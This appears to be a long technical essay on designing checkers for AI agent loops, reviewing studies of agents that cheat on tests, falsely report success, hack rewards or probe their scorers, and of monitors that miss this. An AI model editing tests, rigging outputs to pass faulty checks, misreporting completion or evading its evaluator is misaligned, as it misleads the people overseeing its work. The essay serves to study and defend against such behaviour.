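| What the checker has of its own | In the shop's loop | What the studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Session | The checker has not seen the conversation that produced the patch | A clear gain for Khullar and colleagues; no significant gain over a single self-review for Song, whose two experiments follow below |
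| Model | Another model reviews the patch | Errors still overlap heavily, according to Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues |
| Instructions | The checker works from a different prompt or rubric | Little gain in the few direct comparisons |
| Evidence | The checker runs the code or looks at real orders | None of these studies tested it |

The kinds of separation are easy to confuse because designers often change several at once. rickhigh's practitioner's guide, *Loop / Harness Engineering*, uses "a different model" to mean a separate call made outside the session where the maker produced the work, so only the session has to differ. The guide acknowledges that a model used as a checker can share the maker's blind spots.

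Starting a new session with the same model is the easiest change, and such a reviewer still catches some errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. The same model found 27 per cent of the errors when it reviewed the work in a fresh session. In the arithmetic above, even a checker with a large blind spot cut wrong patches from 20 per cent to 11 per cent.

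The evidence that the fresh session itself is responsible is weaker. The model found 28 per cent when it reviewed in the original session, though with more false alarms. Song at first reported a significant advantage for the fresh session, then withdrew the claim after discovering that most of the findings in one run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. After the correction, a fresh review still beat a second review in the original session, so a designer who adds another review should probably run it in a new session.

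Song's results and those of Khullar's team may differ partly because the tasks differed. Rating a whole patch is easier than locating five separate faults in a document. Song's errors were planted, not mistakes Claude would naturally make, so they are weak evidence about blind spots that a model has both as maker and as checker. Khullar's near-perfect score also warrants some caution, because the bugs came from public repositories and the models may have seen the real fixes in training.

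Using a different model for one of the reviews can catch still more errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up using the same errors, compared pairs of reviews. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so some of the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, did no better than Claude reviewing itself.

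Giving the checker new instructions appears to help least. Hossain and colleagues gave five small models two styles of judging prompt each, and judges with different styles shared as many errors as judges with the same style. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 judges and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. It concluded that changing the prompt adds less than changing the model family. These prompt changes were general ones of wording or format. A prompt that told the shop's checker how discounted refunds work might well remove that blind spot, but someone would first have to know about it.

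Citibank's three reviewers were different people at different desks, roughly like different models in different sessions, but they all relied on the same wrong rule and saw the same entry on the screen. The total about to leave the bank did not depend on that rule, so they could have caught the mistake by comparing it with the $7.8 million that Revlon owed, even without understanding the wash account.

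## What the checker can observe: the signup-page experiment

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) measured how much a checker benefits from having its own evidence. They kept the maker and its task fixed and changed only what the checker could observe.

Park and Choi's interest came from a real loop that ran for about six weeks on a consumer web service. The loop judged its own work and passed an attempt if it produced a new way of analysing the business. It passed all 57 attempts it evaluated, while signups, payments and other outside signals stayed at zero or flat. When a separate program began judging the loop by those signals, the agent switched from analysing to releasing changes. One deployment can't establish the cause of that switch, so Park and Choi present it only as the motivation for their experiment.

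### One maker and three gates

The maker in the experiment is an agent that edits a small web app consisting of a landing page, the signup steps that follow it, and the marketing copy. Its goal is to get as many conversions, or completed signups, as possible. No test suite can confirm that such a page is right, because many different edits might raise conversions.

A simulator stands in for the visitors. It reads four properties of the page: whether it has a clear call to action (a button or link inviting the visitor to sign up), how large the page is, how many steps signup takes, and how long the copy is. It uses a formula to turn these into a probability of signing up, then applies that probability to a fixed group of simulated visitors. The group's random numbers stay the same throughout a run, so a bad edit cannot look good by luck.

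In every run, the breaker was a counter that allowed six attempts. Park and Choi call the checker a gate because its verdict decides which version of the page stays live. An edited page goes live if the gate accepts it; otherwise the harness restores the last accepted version and gives the maker the reason for the rejection. An early version of the apparatus lacked this rollback, so rejected edits stayed on the page, and final conversions did not distinguish one gate from another.

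Park and Choi compared three gates:

- The self-report gate accepts an edit if the maker changed the files and explained why.
- The strong judge is a more capable model than the maker. It reads the maker's summary, the full text of the files, the differences from the live page and its own past verdicts. Its prompt tells it to demand evidence, to reject by default, and to beware of decorative additions that make the page heavier.
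- The measured gate accepts an edit only if the simulator's count rises.

The first two checkers are in-band and the third is out-of-band. The strong judge had access to far more information than the evaluator behind Claude Code's goal command, which cannot open files.

### Keeping the maker away from the count

A maker that could edit the conversion count could raise it without improving the page. To prevent this, Park and Choi ran the maker and the simulator in separate containers (sealed-off software environments), on networks with no route between them. The containers shared only the page's folder, which the simulator could read but not change.

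They also tested this barrier before every run. The simulator's container held a secret string, and the trusted program running the experiment fetched it first to show that the server was working. The maker's container then tried to fetch the string using the server's exact address, and tried to read the simulator's records from its own disk. The run began only if both tries failed. During the run, the program searched the maker's output and files for the string after every attempt. It would have stopped the experiment if it had found the string, but it never did.

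The barrier does not protect the strong judge in the same way, because the judge reads files that the maker wrote. The maker could plant instructions for the judge in the page. Park and Choi saw no sign of this, but they also gave the maker no reason to try it.

### What each gate let through

The maker claimed in all 54 attempts that its edit would raise conversions, but in 30 of them (56 per cent) conversions stayed level or fell. Because the maker made the same claim for every edit, the claim could not help the checker tell good edits from bad ones, and the self-report gate accepted them all.

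| Gate | Edits accepted, of 18 | Accepted edits that lowered conversions | Real improvements rejected, of 8 | Mean final conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 18 | 10 | 0 | 76.7 |
| Strong judge | 9 | 4 | 3 | 86.7 |
| Measured | 8 | 0 | 0 | 113.0 |

The starting page averaged 33.3 conversions. The numbers of edits follow from the rates Park and Choi report for three runs under each gate.

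Four of the nine edits the strong judge accepted, or 44 per cent, lowered conversions. Park and Choi emphasise this share of accepted edits and call it the progress mirage rate. The judge accepted four of the ten bad edits, or 40 per cent, and rejected three of the eight real improvements, or 37.5 per cent.

The judge's reasons were sensible. It accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits because the change looked clean and easy to use, but the heavier page lost 23 conversions. It also accepted a short line of social proof (signs that other people already use the service), which reduced conversions by 10. It rejected two rewrites, citing possible broken links, but they would have gained 15 and 16 conversions.

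Eighteen edits are too few to show whether the judge could tell good edits from bad ones. Accepting nine of them at random would let through four or fewer of the bad ones about a third of the time. Park and Choi say in one passage that the judge's verdicts leaned in the right direction, and in another that they were effectively independent of the result.

### One run from 33 to 104 and back to 91

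The first run under the self-report gate shows how a loop can lose ground while approving every step.

| Attempt | Edit | Change | Conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 33 |
| 1 | Removed two steps before signup | +14 | 47 |
| 2 | Added a headline about benefits and a clear call to action | +48 | 95 |
| 3 | Removed a verification step | +9 | 104 |
| 4 | Added social proof above the call to action | −6 | 98 |
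| 5 | Put an email field on the landing page | −1 | 97 |
| 6 | Added a testimonial from a named customer | −6 | 91 |

The first three edits removed obvious obstacles, and the standard advice about signup pages happened to match the simulator's formula. The maker kept following standard advice after it stopped working, and recorded all six edits as improvements. A gate that measured each edit's effect would have rejected the last three and kept the page at 104.

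Conversions also fell after a good start in the other two self-report runs. On average, the page peaked at 95.0 conversions and ended 19 per cent lower, at 76.7. Under the strong judge, conversions fell from 100.0 to 86.7.

The measured gate also gave the maker the current count and the size of the change after each attempt, which might have helped it choose better edits. To test this, Park and Choi ran a variant that returned only "accept" or "reject". It ended at 110.0 conversions on average, against 113.0 with the numbers, so most of the benefit seems to come from which edits the gate lets through. Three runs are too few to rule out a smaller benefit from the numbers, and Park and Choi are inconsistent on this point. They write that the maker proposed fewer harmful edits under the measured gate, but their results give the same 56 per cent of unproductive edits for all three gates.

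Returning only the verdict may also be safer because it reveals less of the simulator's formula. Park and Choi warn that over a very long run a maker could work out the formula from the numbers.

### A task whose answer is in the files

If the judge failed because the result was hidden from it, it should succeed when the result is visible. Park and Choi tested this with a control task in which the page had to meet five requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of copy. The score was the number of requirements met. Every gate had the list, and a checker could work out the score by reading the files.

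The strong judge did not wrongly accept any edits on this task, and it rejected no real improvements. After the page met all five requirements, the maker kept polishing the wording, and the judge correctly rejected those edits as adding nothing. The self-report gate still did badly, since half of the edits it accepted brought no gain.

An earlier version of the apparatus cut off part of the text that the judge read, and 17 per cent of the judge's acceptances on the control task were wrong. The errors disappeared when Park and Choi gave the judge the full text, the differences from the live page and its own past verdicts. When a judge fails, a designer should therefore first check what information it received.

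The control supports Park and Choi's explanation but leaves open exactly what the judge was missing. On the signup task, the judge could have worked out all four properties of the page from the files, but it did not have the formula for how much each property mattered to the simulated visitors. On the control task, it had both the files and the formula.

A checker that knows the formula might therefore do as well as one that sees the result. Nobody has such a formula for real customers, but past measurements are a partial substitute. A judge that had read the measured effects of earlier edits might have learned that extra copy reduces signups. Park and Choi did not test this, and it would be the most useful condition to add.

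### How much the design settled in advance

The measured gate accepts an edit only when the count rises, and Park and Choi use the same count to decide whether an acceptance was wrong. By definition, then, its error rate is zero, as they acknowledge, and its page never gets worse. The error rates of the two in-band gates are the informative results, because they could have come out differently.

The measured gate's lead in final conversions is less secure than the averages suggest. Its three runs ended at 92, 117 and 130 conversions, and the lowest is only one more than the self-report run traced above. Each gate also judged a different sequence of edits, because the maker started afresh in every run. A fairer comparison would have all the gates judge the same saved set of edits. The experiment used only one model as the maker and one as the strong judge.

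Park and Choi also changed their definition of an error. Their draft plan counted an accepted edit as an error only if conversions stayed exactly level. By that definition, all three gates score zero on the signup task, because every bad edit that the in-band gates accepted lowered conversions. The paper instead counts accepted edits that left conversions level or lowered them, which is more sensible because losing signups is worse than gaining none. It reports the figures under both definitions. However, Park and Choi had not frozen their plan before taking the measurements, so they describe the work as exploratory.

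The simulator is a bigger concern because its formula gives no credit for social proof, so a testimonial can only make the page longer and heavier. A judge that expects testimonials to help is wrong in the simulator because the designers decided they don't. Park and Choi reply that plausible ideas often fail in large companies' experiments, by some reports about two-thirds of the time. That makes the simulator believable, but it does not show that a judge cannot predict which ideas will succeed.

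### Whether real visitors are as hard to predict

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) tested this on real websites. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to different visitors and measures which performs better. A Gemini model looked at screenshots from 330 such tests and predicted the winners. Its agreement with the results was 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the tests with statistically significant results, it was 0.11, too low to distinguish from chance, and a larger Gemini model did no better.

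Fifteen human experts did no better. They agreed with one another fairly often, at 0.53 on the same scale, but their agreement with the real outcomes was about zero. In one case, two panels of judges voted 36 to 0 for an interactive product introduction, although visitors had significantly preferred the plain signup page. The experts and the models apparently share beliefs about what makes a good page, much as Citibank's reviewers shared a rule about the wash account.

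Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells website tests with simulated shoppers, so a mostly negative result is somewhat more credible. A later Squoosh paper, *Squoosh Bench* (Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues, 2026), is much more optimistic. The researchers trained a model on records of how people browse websites, then had it predict whether each of 318 A/B tests was a win for the old page, a win for the new one, or inconclusive. It was right 84 per cent of the time. Three general-purpose models were right between 51 and 62 per cent of the time, and always predicting a win for the new page would have scored 43 per cent.

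The company tested its own product on private data and does not know how much the websites overlap with those in the training data, so the 84 per cent figure needs independent confirmation. If confirmed, it weakens Park and Choi's claim that an open-ended goal requires a checker with direct access to the world, because a model could instead rely on knowledge from its training. Pasula and colleagues recommend their forecasts only for choosing which pages to test first, and their model missed 19 of the 137 new pages that won.

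### Evidence in view that the checker misses

In-band checking has done well on code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems and left the tests where the agents could exploit them. Model judges read each problem and the final solution and decided whether the agent had cheated, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. On problems with clear specifications, the GPT-5 judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case of cheating.

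Park and Choi take this as support for their account, since an answer typed into the code is visible to anyone who reads it. But the evidence is thin, because the judges' scores rest on only 12 true cases in 308 submissions and the researchers did not check every submission their detectors had passed. The judges were also looking for cheating, which is easier than establishing that a program works. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on larger codebases.

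Their experiment also complicates the preference for outside evidence. Tests hidden from the agents added little to the judges' verdicts. Three of Claude Code's solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones, without solving the general problem. A reader of the code can notice such a shortcut even when every test misses it.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports the opposite problem, in which judges failed despite having useful evidence. Advani studied false success, where an agent reports a task as done but the system's records show otherwise. For example, an agent might tell a customer that it has submitted a return when no return exists. In simulated customer service, 45 per cent of failures in the airline setting and 48 per cent in the retail setting ended with such a claim.

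Advani asked five models to judge these cases from the record of each conversation, using five prompts. No combination scored above 0.65 on the scale Khullar's team used, where guessing scores 0.5. Giving judges the full specification of the task did not help. A simple classifier that counts words and pairs of words scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The record therefore contained usable signs of failure, but the agent's confident closing message swayed the judges.

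Advani also reports a score of 0.54 for judges on a second benchmark, but that figure shows little. The comparison included only failed attempts, some of which the agents had reported as successes and some as failures. A perfect judge would mark them all as incomplete and score 0.5.

The word-counting classifier does not replace a gate. When it flagged a tenth of the cases for review, it caught 72 per cent of the false successes, against 13 per cent for the best judge, but half of its flags were false alarms. It also did much worse when Advani trained it on airline cases and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Its training examples were labelled partly from the system's own records, so training gave it some out-of-band evidence.

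Together with the control task, these results suggest that visible evidence is necessary for an in-band judge but may not be enough. The control task reduced success to five facts that a judge could count, while Advani's judges had to trace a long series of actions and notice that one was missing.

A fresh judge can still catch many errors without any new evidence. In *RUIBench* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, Claude Code ended 82 per cent of its failed episodes by claiming success, and Codex 71 per cent. A fresh judge, shown only the final images the agents had already received, recognised 70 per cent of Claude Code's false claims and 81 per cent of Codex's. A picture of the finished scene is probably easier to judge than a long record of actions.

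An out-of-band checker can also check the wrong place. *VeriCUA* (2026) compared ways of checking agents that operate phone and desktop apps. A model judge wrongly passed 15.4 per cent of failures on the phone tasks and 27.9 per cent on the desktop tasks. Automatically generated checking scripts had similar error rates, at 16.9 and 25.9 per cent. Such scripts can query the wrong location if nobody has inspected the app first. A verifier that examined the running app before writing its checks reduced the rates to 7.7 and 13.9 per cent, but it gave no verdict on about a fifth of the cases.

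### When the measurement is too narrow

The third edit in the run above gained nine conversions by removing a verification step. The simulator scored it as an improvement because it counts all signups, genuine or not. In another run, the strong judge rejected an edit that removed email verification because it would inflate the number of unverified signups. The edit raised conversions by seven, so under Park and Choi's rules the rejection counts as one of the judge's three false rejections. Many site owners would agree with the judge. If that edit does not count as an improvement, the judge wrongly rejected two of seven improvements.

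The measured gate does not protect against such an edit. Its evidence is genuine and the maker cannot tamper with it, but the gate counts signups rather than the customers the owner wants. Park and Choi suggest adjusting the metric for quality or using several signals. For example, the discount shop could count only orders that customers keep, but it would then have to wait until the return period ended to judge each attempt.

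Tests of code can be too narrow in the same way. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a database task that required the same indexes, which speed up searches, on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two relevant tests passed, and the agent said everything was complete. But for some tables, which the tests didn't cover, the code stopped before the step that ensured the indexes were there.

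Real measurements are also noisy, whereas the simulator's count is exact and immediate. On a real website, chance alone would make about half of all useless edits appear to raise conversions, and a gate that accepts any increase would accept them. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting a rise from 5 to 5.5 per cent takes roughly 31,000 visitors for each version of the page, so a small shop might wait months for one result. The measured gate would also reject useful work that isn't meant to raise conversions, such as tidying the code, and any change that lowers conversions until a second change is made.

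An in-band judge can partly compensate for a narrow metric. If Park and Choi had required both the strong judge and the count to approve each of the judge's eighteen edits, five would have passed, all of them gains. The count would have blocked the four harmful edits that the judge approved. A person could have reviewed the three edits that raised conversions but that the judge rejected, including the removal of email verification.

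## Whether the maker can alter its tests

Park and Choi sealed their simulator in its own container so that the maker could not reach the count. Most coding loops have no such barrier. The tests usually sit in the same folder as the source code, so an agent that can edit the code can also edit the tests.

Suppose somebody wrote one of the shop's tests while the discount bug was live, and copied the wrong total into it as the expected answer. Every correct patch now fails that test. The model could keep submitting correct patches until the counter reaches five. It could rewrite the test, or add a special case that makes the code return the wrong total for that one order. It could also stop and tell the programmer that the test is wrong. The programmer determines which of these options the model has by choosing what it can read, write and decide.

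### Tasks that no honest patch can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately built such tasks for *ImpossibleBench*. They took tasks from LiveCodeBench (short contest puzzles) and SWE-bench (bugs from real software projects) and had a model change the tests to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one test has a wrong expected answer. For example, a function for recognising primes must report that 7 is not prime. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds a contradictory copy. The collection has 103 puzzles and 349 bugs, each in both versions.

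The instructions told the agent to follow the specification, to stop and explain if a test contradicted it, and not to modify the tests. An agent that obeys will fail the impossible tasks, whose tests contradict the specification, so the ideal pass rate is zero and every pass shows that the agent violated the specification. Zhong and colleagues call this pass rate the cheating rate. On an ordinary benchmark, somebody has to read the code to find out whether a pass is an honest repair or a trick.

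This method only works if the altered tests are impossible to pass honestly. For the real bugs, the researchers ran each altered suite against the project's own fix and against the unchanged code, and discarded the task if either one passed. That removed 8.8 per cent of the one-off tasks and 3.4 per cent of the conflicting ones. The puzzles came without standard solutions, so the researchers did not check them this way.

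A pass doesn't show why the agent broke the specification. Many programmers treat the tests as the authority on what code should do, and a model that does the same isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. The cheating rate also isn't an estimate of how often models cheat on ordinary work, where the tests and the specification mostly agree.

When models could edit the tests and submit up to ten times, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off bugs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 54 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 48 per cent and OpenAI's o3 39 per cent. On the conflicting bugs, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent, Opus 4.1 50 per cent and o3 49 per cent. Models cheated much less on the puzzles under the same strict instructions, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent of the one-off puzzles.

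The models also cheated in different ways. On the conflicting bugs, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which accounted for over 79 per cent of their passes. GPT-5 and o3 edited tests too, but they also wrote code that recognised the test or rigged the comparison. Locking the test files prevents the edits but not these other methods.

### Write access, read access and an honest exit

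Zhong and colleagues then varied the conditions, and most changes effectively gave the maker more or less authority. The rates below are for the real-bug tasks, as of October 2025.

| Change | Authority it affects | Cheating rate | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the tests read-only | The maker loses write access to the checker | Falls most for models that mainly edit tests, such as Opus 4.1 | Little or no loss |
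| Hide the tests | The maker loses read access as well | Near zero | Fewer solved |
| Allow one submission instead of several | The maker gets no retry after a failure | 38 to 33 per cent, averaged over all models | 83 to 80 per cent solved |
| Let the maker hand the task to a person | The maker may end the loop without success | GPT-5: 54 to 9 per cent; o3: 49 to 12; much less effect on Opus 4.1 | Small loss |
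| Tighten the instructions | None | GPT-5: 66 to 54 per cent; Opus 4.1: 55 to 50 | No significant loss on the puzzles |

Hiding the tests reduced cheating the most. This partly follows from the setup, because a maker can hardly fit its code to a wrong answer it has never seen. The near-zero rate shows that hidden tests are hard to exploit, but not that the models became more inclined to follow the specification. Hiding the tests also hurts performance the most on ordinary tasks, where a maker that isn't cheating can use them to work out what the programmer wants.

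A checker stays hidden only if the maker can't look for it. OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how their scorer worked.

Read-only access is the easiest protection to add, and it still lets the maker read the tests. Instead of blocking edits, the harness can restore the original files before scoring, as Zhong and colleagues did. In the shop's loop, this takes a few lines of code, but it doesn't prevent the special case for that one order.

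For GPT-5 and o3, letting the agent hand the task to a human offered the best tradeoff. An agent that found an error in the task could submit a fixed phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the loop immediately. The original instructions had already told the agent to stop if the tests were wrong, but the loop gave it no way to do so. It returned the failed tests and waited for another submission. A model that tried to follow the instructions was therefore repeatedly made to continue, which may explain some of the cheating.

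Letting a maker give up early is fairly harmless, but in Claude Code's goal command the evaluator makes that decision, by returning a verdict of "impossible". A maker that finds a faulty test has to explain the problem in the conversation and persuade the evaluator.

Extra submissions help a maker exploit faulty tests as well as do honest work, because the list of failed tests that helps it repair its patch also reveals which wrong answer a faulty test requires. The next section covers a separate danger, that more attempts give an imperfect checker more chances to err even if the maker never tries to exploit it.

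Instructions reduced cheating far more on small tasks than on large ones. On the conflicting puzzles, the strictest wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92 per cent to 1 per cent, though o3 still cheated on 33 per cent. On the real bugs, cheating fell by only 12 percentage points for GPT-5 and 5 for Opus 4.1, according to the table.

A second model reading the transcript is a weak substitute for these restrictions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 detected 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on the puzzles, but on the real bugs Sonnet 4 detected only 42 to 50 per cent and Opus 4 57 to 65 per cent. In one case that Opus 4 missed, the maker said its violation was for "backward compatibility", or keeping older code working. This sounded plausible even though the task was to stop preferring the old behaviour.

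### The same test on 2026 models

The models in *ImpossibleBench* are now at least a year old. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a smaller version of the benchmark in September and October 2026. They wrote 20 short Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. The agent could read and write files and run the tests. They told it to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

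| Model | Cheated, of 120 runs | Cheated by editing the tests | Cheated, but clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between companies is striking. The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of its runs. GPT-5 had cheated at a similar rate, over 85 per cent, when Zhong and colleagues gave it comparably loose instructions on the puzzles. The tasks differ, so the two figures don't measure a trend, but they give no sign of improvement at OpenAI. (Claude helped Ozer and Nti write their data-collection code. The main outcome came from running the agents' code, and the transcripts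 are public.)

Only 27 of the 467 runs with cheating involved an edit to the test file, so locking that file would have directly prevented 6 per cent of the cheating. In the rest, the maker left the tests unchanged and altered its own code to satisfy the faulty test. Its report that all tests passed was true, and a harness that reran the unchanged tests would have produced the same result.

After the main experiment, Ozer and Nti added an instruction that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test. They told the agent to leave such a test failing and explain the conflict, and that this was an acceptable outcome. No model cheated in the 280 runs that followed. Under the matching original conditions, the five models that cheated had done so 88 per cent of the time.

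The new wording settled which instruction wins and also gave the maker an honest way to finish, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. It was also an exploratory addition on very small tasks. In 2025, GPT-5 had a similarly low cheating rate of 1 per cent on the puzzles, but under similarly strict instructions it still cheated on more than half of the real bugs with conflicting tests. The wording is easy to add and every loop should have it, but I would not expect it to eliminate cheating in a large codebase.

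Telling the agent that a human auditor would review every file change worked less well. Kimi K3's cheating fell from 57 of 60 runs to 26, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 97 per cent to 75, but DeepSeek's and Qwen's barely changed.

Other studies from 2026 also give mixed results for instructions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and reported in August that a rule in the prompt reduced reward hacking only from 60 to 54 per cent of runs. Model judges decided what counted as hacking, so the measure is less clear-cut than a pass on an impossible task. *CheatBench* (2026) reported in September that newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, found more of the planted clues than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and acted on more of those they found.

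*Every Model Cheats* (July 2026), a study of hacking exercises, reports more encouraging results. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of 23 tasks, but 11 of those passes involved cheating. With one of two alternative prompts, it passed 20 tasks without cheating on any of them, so it had evidently been cheating on tasks it could do honestly. The other prompt eliminated even attempts to cheat, but passes fell to 14.

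### What a locked evaluator costs

In machine-learning work, the checker is often a scoring script, which the maker may be able to edit. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured what it takes to protect such a script. Their agents had to improve programs that classify credit risks, images and the sentiment of sentences. An agent could fake an improvement by changing how the script calculates or reports the score, or by training the program on its test data.

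Atinafu and Cohen tested two safeguards: the harness computed the score with its own clean copy of the scoring script, and the training code was blocked from reading the test data. Scripted attacks that tried both altering the script and reading the data succeeded in every episode when either safeguard was missing, and in none when both were in place. Write access to the checker and read access to its answers therefore need separate protection.

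Agents asked only to improve the score changed the scoring script in half of their episodes and never read the test data during training. Using the clean copy reduced successful tampering from 50 per cent to zero but increased the median running time by 25 to 31 per cent. In control runs where the agent made no edits, both locks together added only about 2 per cent.

The 50 per cent figure, from March 2026, is weak evidence about current agents. The models were TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, small chat models from 2024, and models that weak might edit the scoring script through clumsiness as easily as in an attempt to cheat. The figure also pools two agent designs, so it would be the same if one design always changed the script and the other never did.

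The running-time figures also depend on the task. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the extra time to integrity checks, trusted scoring and repeated evaluations. If the shop's test suite finishes in seconds, running it from a clean copy should add little to the time the model spends writing a patch.

### Visible tests and longer programs

A maker that cannot change the tests, and has no wish to cheat, can still produce a program that passes them and doesn't work. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this with 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. Each task has two sets of tests. The visible tests try the features one at a time, and the maker can run them as often as it likes. The hidden tests combine the same features, as a real user would, without adding any requirement that the specification doesn't contain. The measure is

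gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

In results published in May 2026, all the agents passed nearly all of the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests differed. For every tenfold increase in lines of code, the 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden pass rates, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Program size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

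Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but the label is too broad for most of what they found. One database program passed every visible test because its commands for joining, grouping and filtering tables each worked alone. They failed when a query combined them, and the program passed only 35 per cent of the hidden tests. Deliberate exploits were rare. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if the gap arises mostly because models can't build the whole system. By contrast, in *ImpossibleBench*, where passing requires breaking the specification, the more capable models generally cheated more.

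One deliberate exploit shows how the loop itself can favour a fake solution. Codex was asked to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. It produced a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program around Codex kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it kept the table.

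Showing the maker more of the tests had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler task it grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it hardly changed.

Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests added little to a model judge's verdict, but they used short contest problems. The *SpecBench* results suggest that hidden tests become more valuable as the program grows, particularly if they combine features that the visible tests try separately. The shop could give the maker the tests for discounts and for refunds, and keep back a few that refund a discounted order. The harness should run the hidden tests only after the visible suite passes, and send any failure to a person. If it returned the failures to the maker after every attempt, the maker could fit its code to the hidden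 tests too.

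## How many attempts to allow when the checker errs

Even an honest maker can get wrong work accepted if it tries often enough. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, measured how much this matters for code. It responded to a common hope at the time that a cheap, weak model could match a strong one by retrying until it passed the tests.

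### A ceiling that more attempts cannot raise

Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks that come with a few tests each. They used the original tests as the checker, then used the many more tests in later versions of both collections to determine whether accepted programs were correct. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

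A loop with no limit on attempts runs until a program passes the checker, so its accuracy is the share of passing programs that are correct. More attempts can't raise that share. For many of the weaker models, the share was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so they could not have matched it with any number of attempts.

The researchers then penalized mistakes. A right program earned one point, a wrong program that passed the original tests lost between zero and eight points, and a task with no passing program scored zero. There was no penalty for computation. When the penalty for a wrong program was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero. With more attempts, the quality of accepted programs fell quickly for Llama 3.1 70B but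 only slowly for the Code Llama family, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### The chance of accepting wrong work

The ceiling follows from a short calculation. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, a the chance that the checker passes correct work, and f the chance that it passes wrong work. An attempt ends in a correct acceptance with probability pa and in a false acceptance with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the checker rejects it, with probability

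q = 1 − pa − (1 − p)f

The loop reaches attempt k only if the checker rejected the first k − 1, which has probability q^(k − 1) if the attempts are independent. The chance of a false acceptance at attempt k is therefore (1 − p)f × q^(k − 1). Adding this up over n attempts gives

chance of a false acceptance within n attempts = (1 − p)f × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

Suppose the maker cannot fix a bug, so p is zero, and the checker passes 10 per cent of wrong patches, so f is 0.1. The chance that the loop accepts a wrong patch is 10 per cent with one attempt, 41 per cent with five and 65 per cent with ten. If the maker and checker share a blind spot, f can be much higher. At the 55 per cent miss rate worked out earlier for such a pair, the loop would almost certainly accept a wrong patch within five attempts.

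Replacing (1 − p)f with pa at the front of the formula gives the chance of a correct acceptance. Emadi (2026) sets out both formulas in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* and shows that raising n increases the chances of correct and wrong acceptance in the same proportion, so the share of accepted answers that are right doesn't depend on n. In Emadi's example, with p = 0.2, a = 0.9 and f = 0.05, about 82 per cent of accepted answers are right whether the limit is one attempt or a hundred.

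Every attempt then also has the same value. If a wrong answer loses five times what a right one gains, each attempt in the example loses 0.02 on average, and the loop should not start. If it loses four times as much, each attempt gains 0.02 on average, and if computing is free, the loop should run until the checker accepts an answer. When all tasks are alike, the best limit is zero or infinity. A limit of three or five makes sense only when some tasks are harder than others and nobody knows in advance which ones.

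### Why the fourth attempt can lose value

Suppose the shop has 1,000 bugs. The maker cannot repair 500 of them, and each patch it writes for the other 500 has a 50 per cent chance of being correct. The checker passes 90 per cent of correct patches and 10 per cent of wrong ones. A correct patch adds one point, an accepted wrong patch subtracts one, and the amount of computing used does not affect the score.

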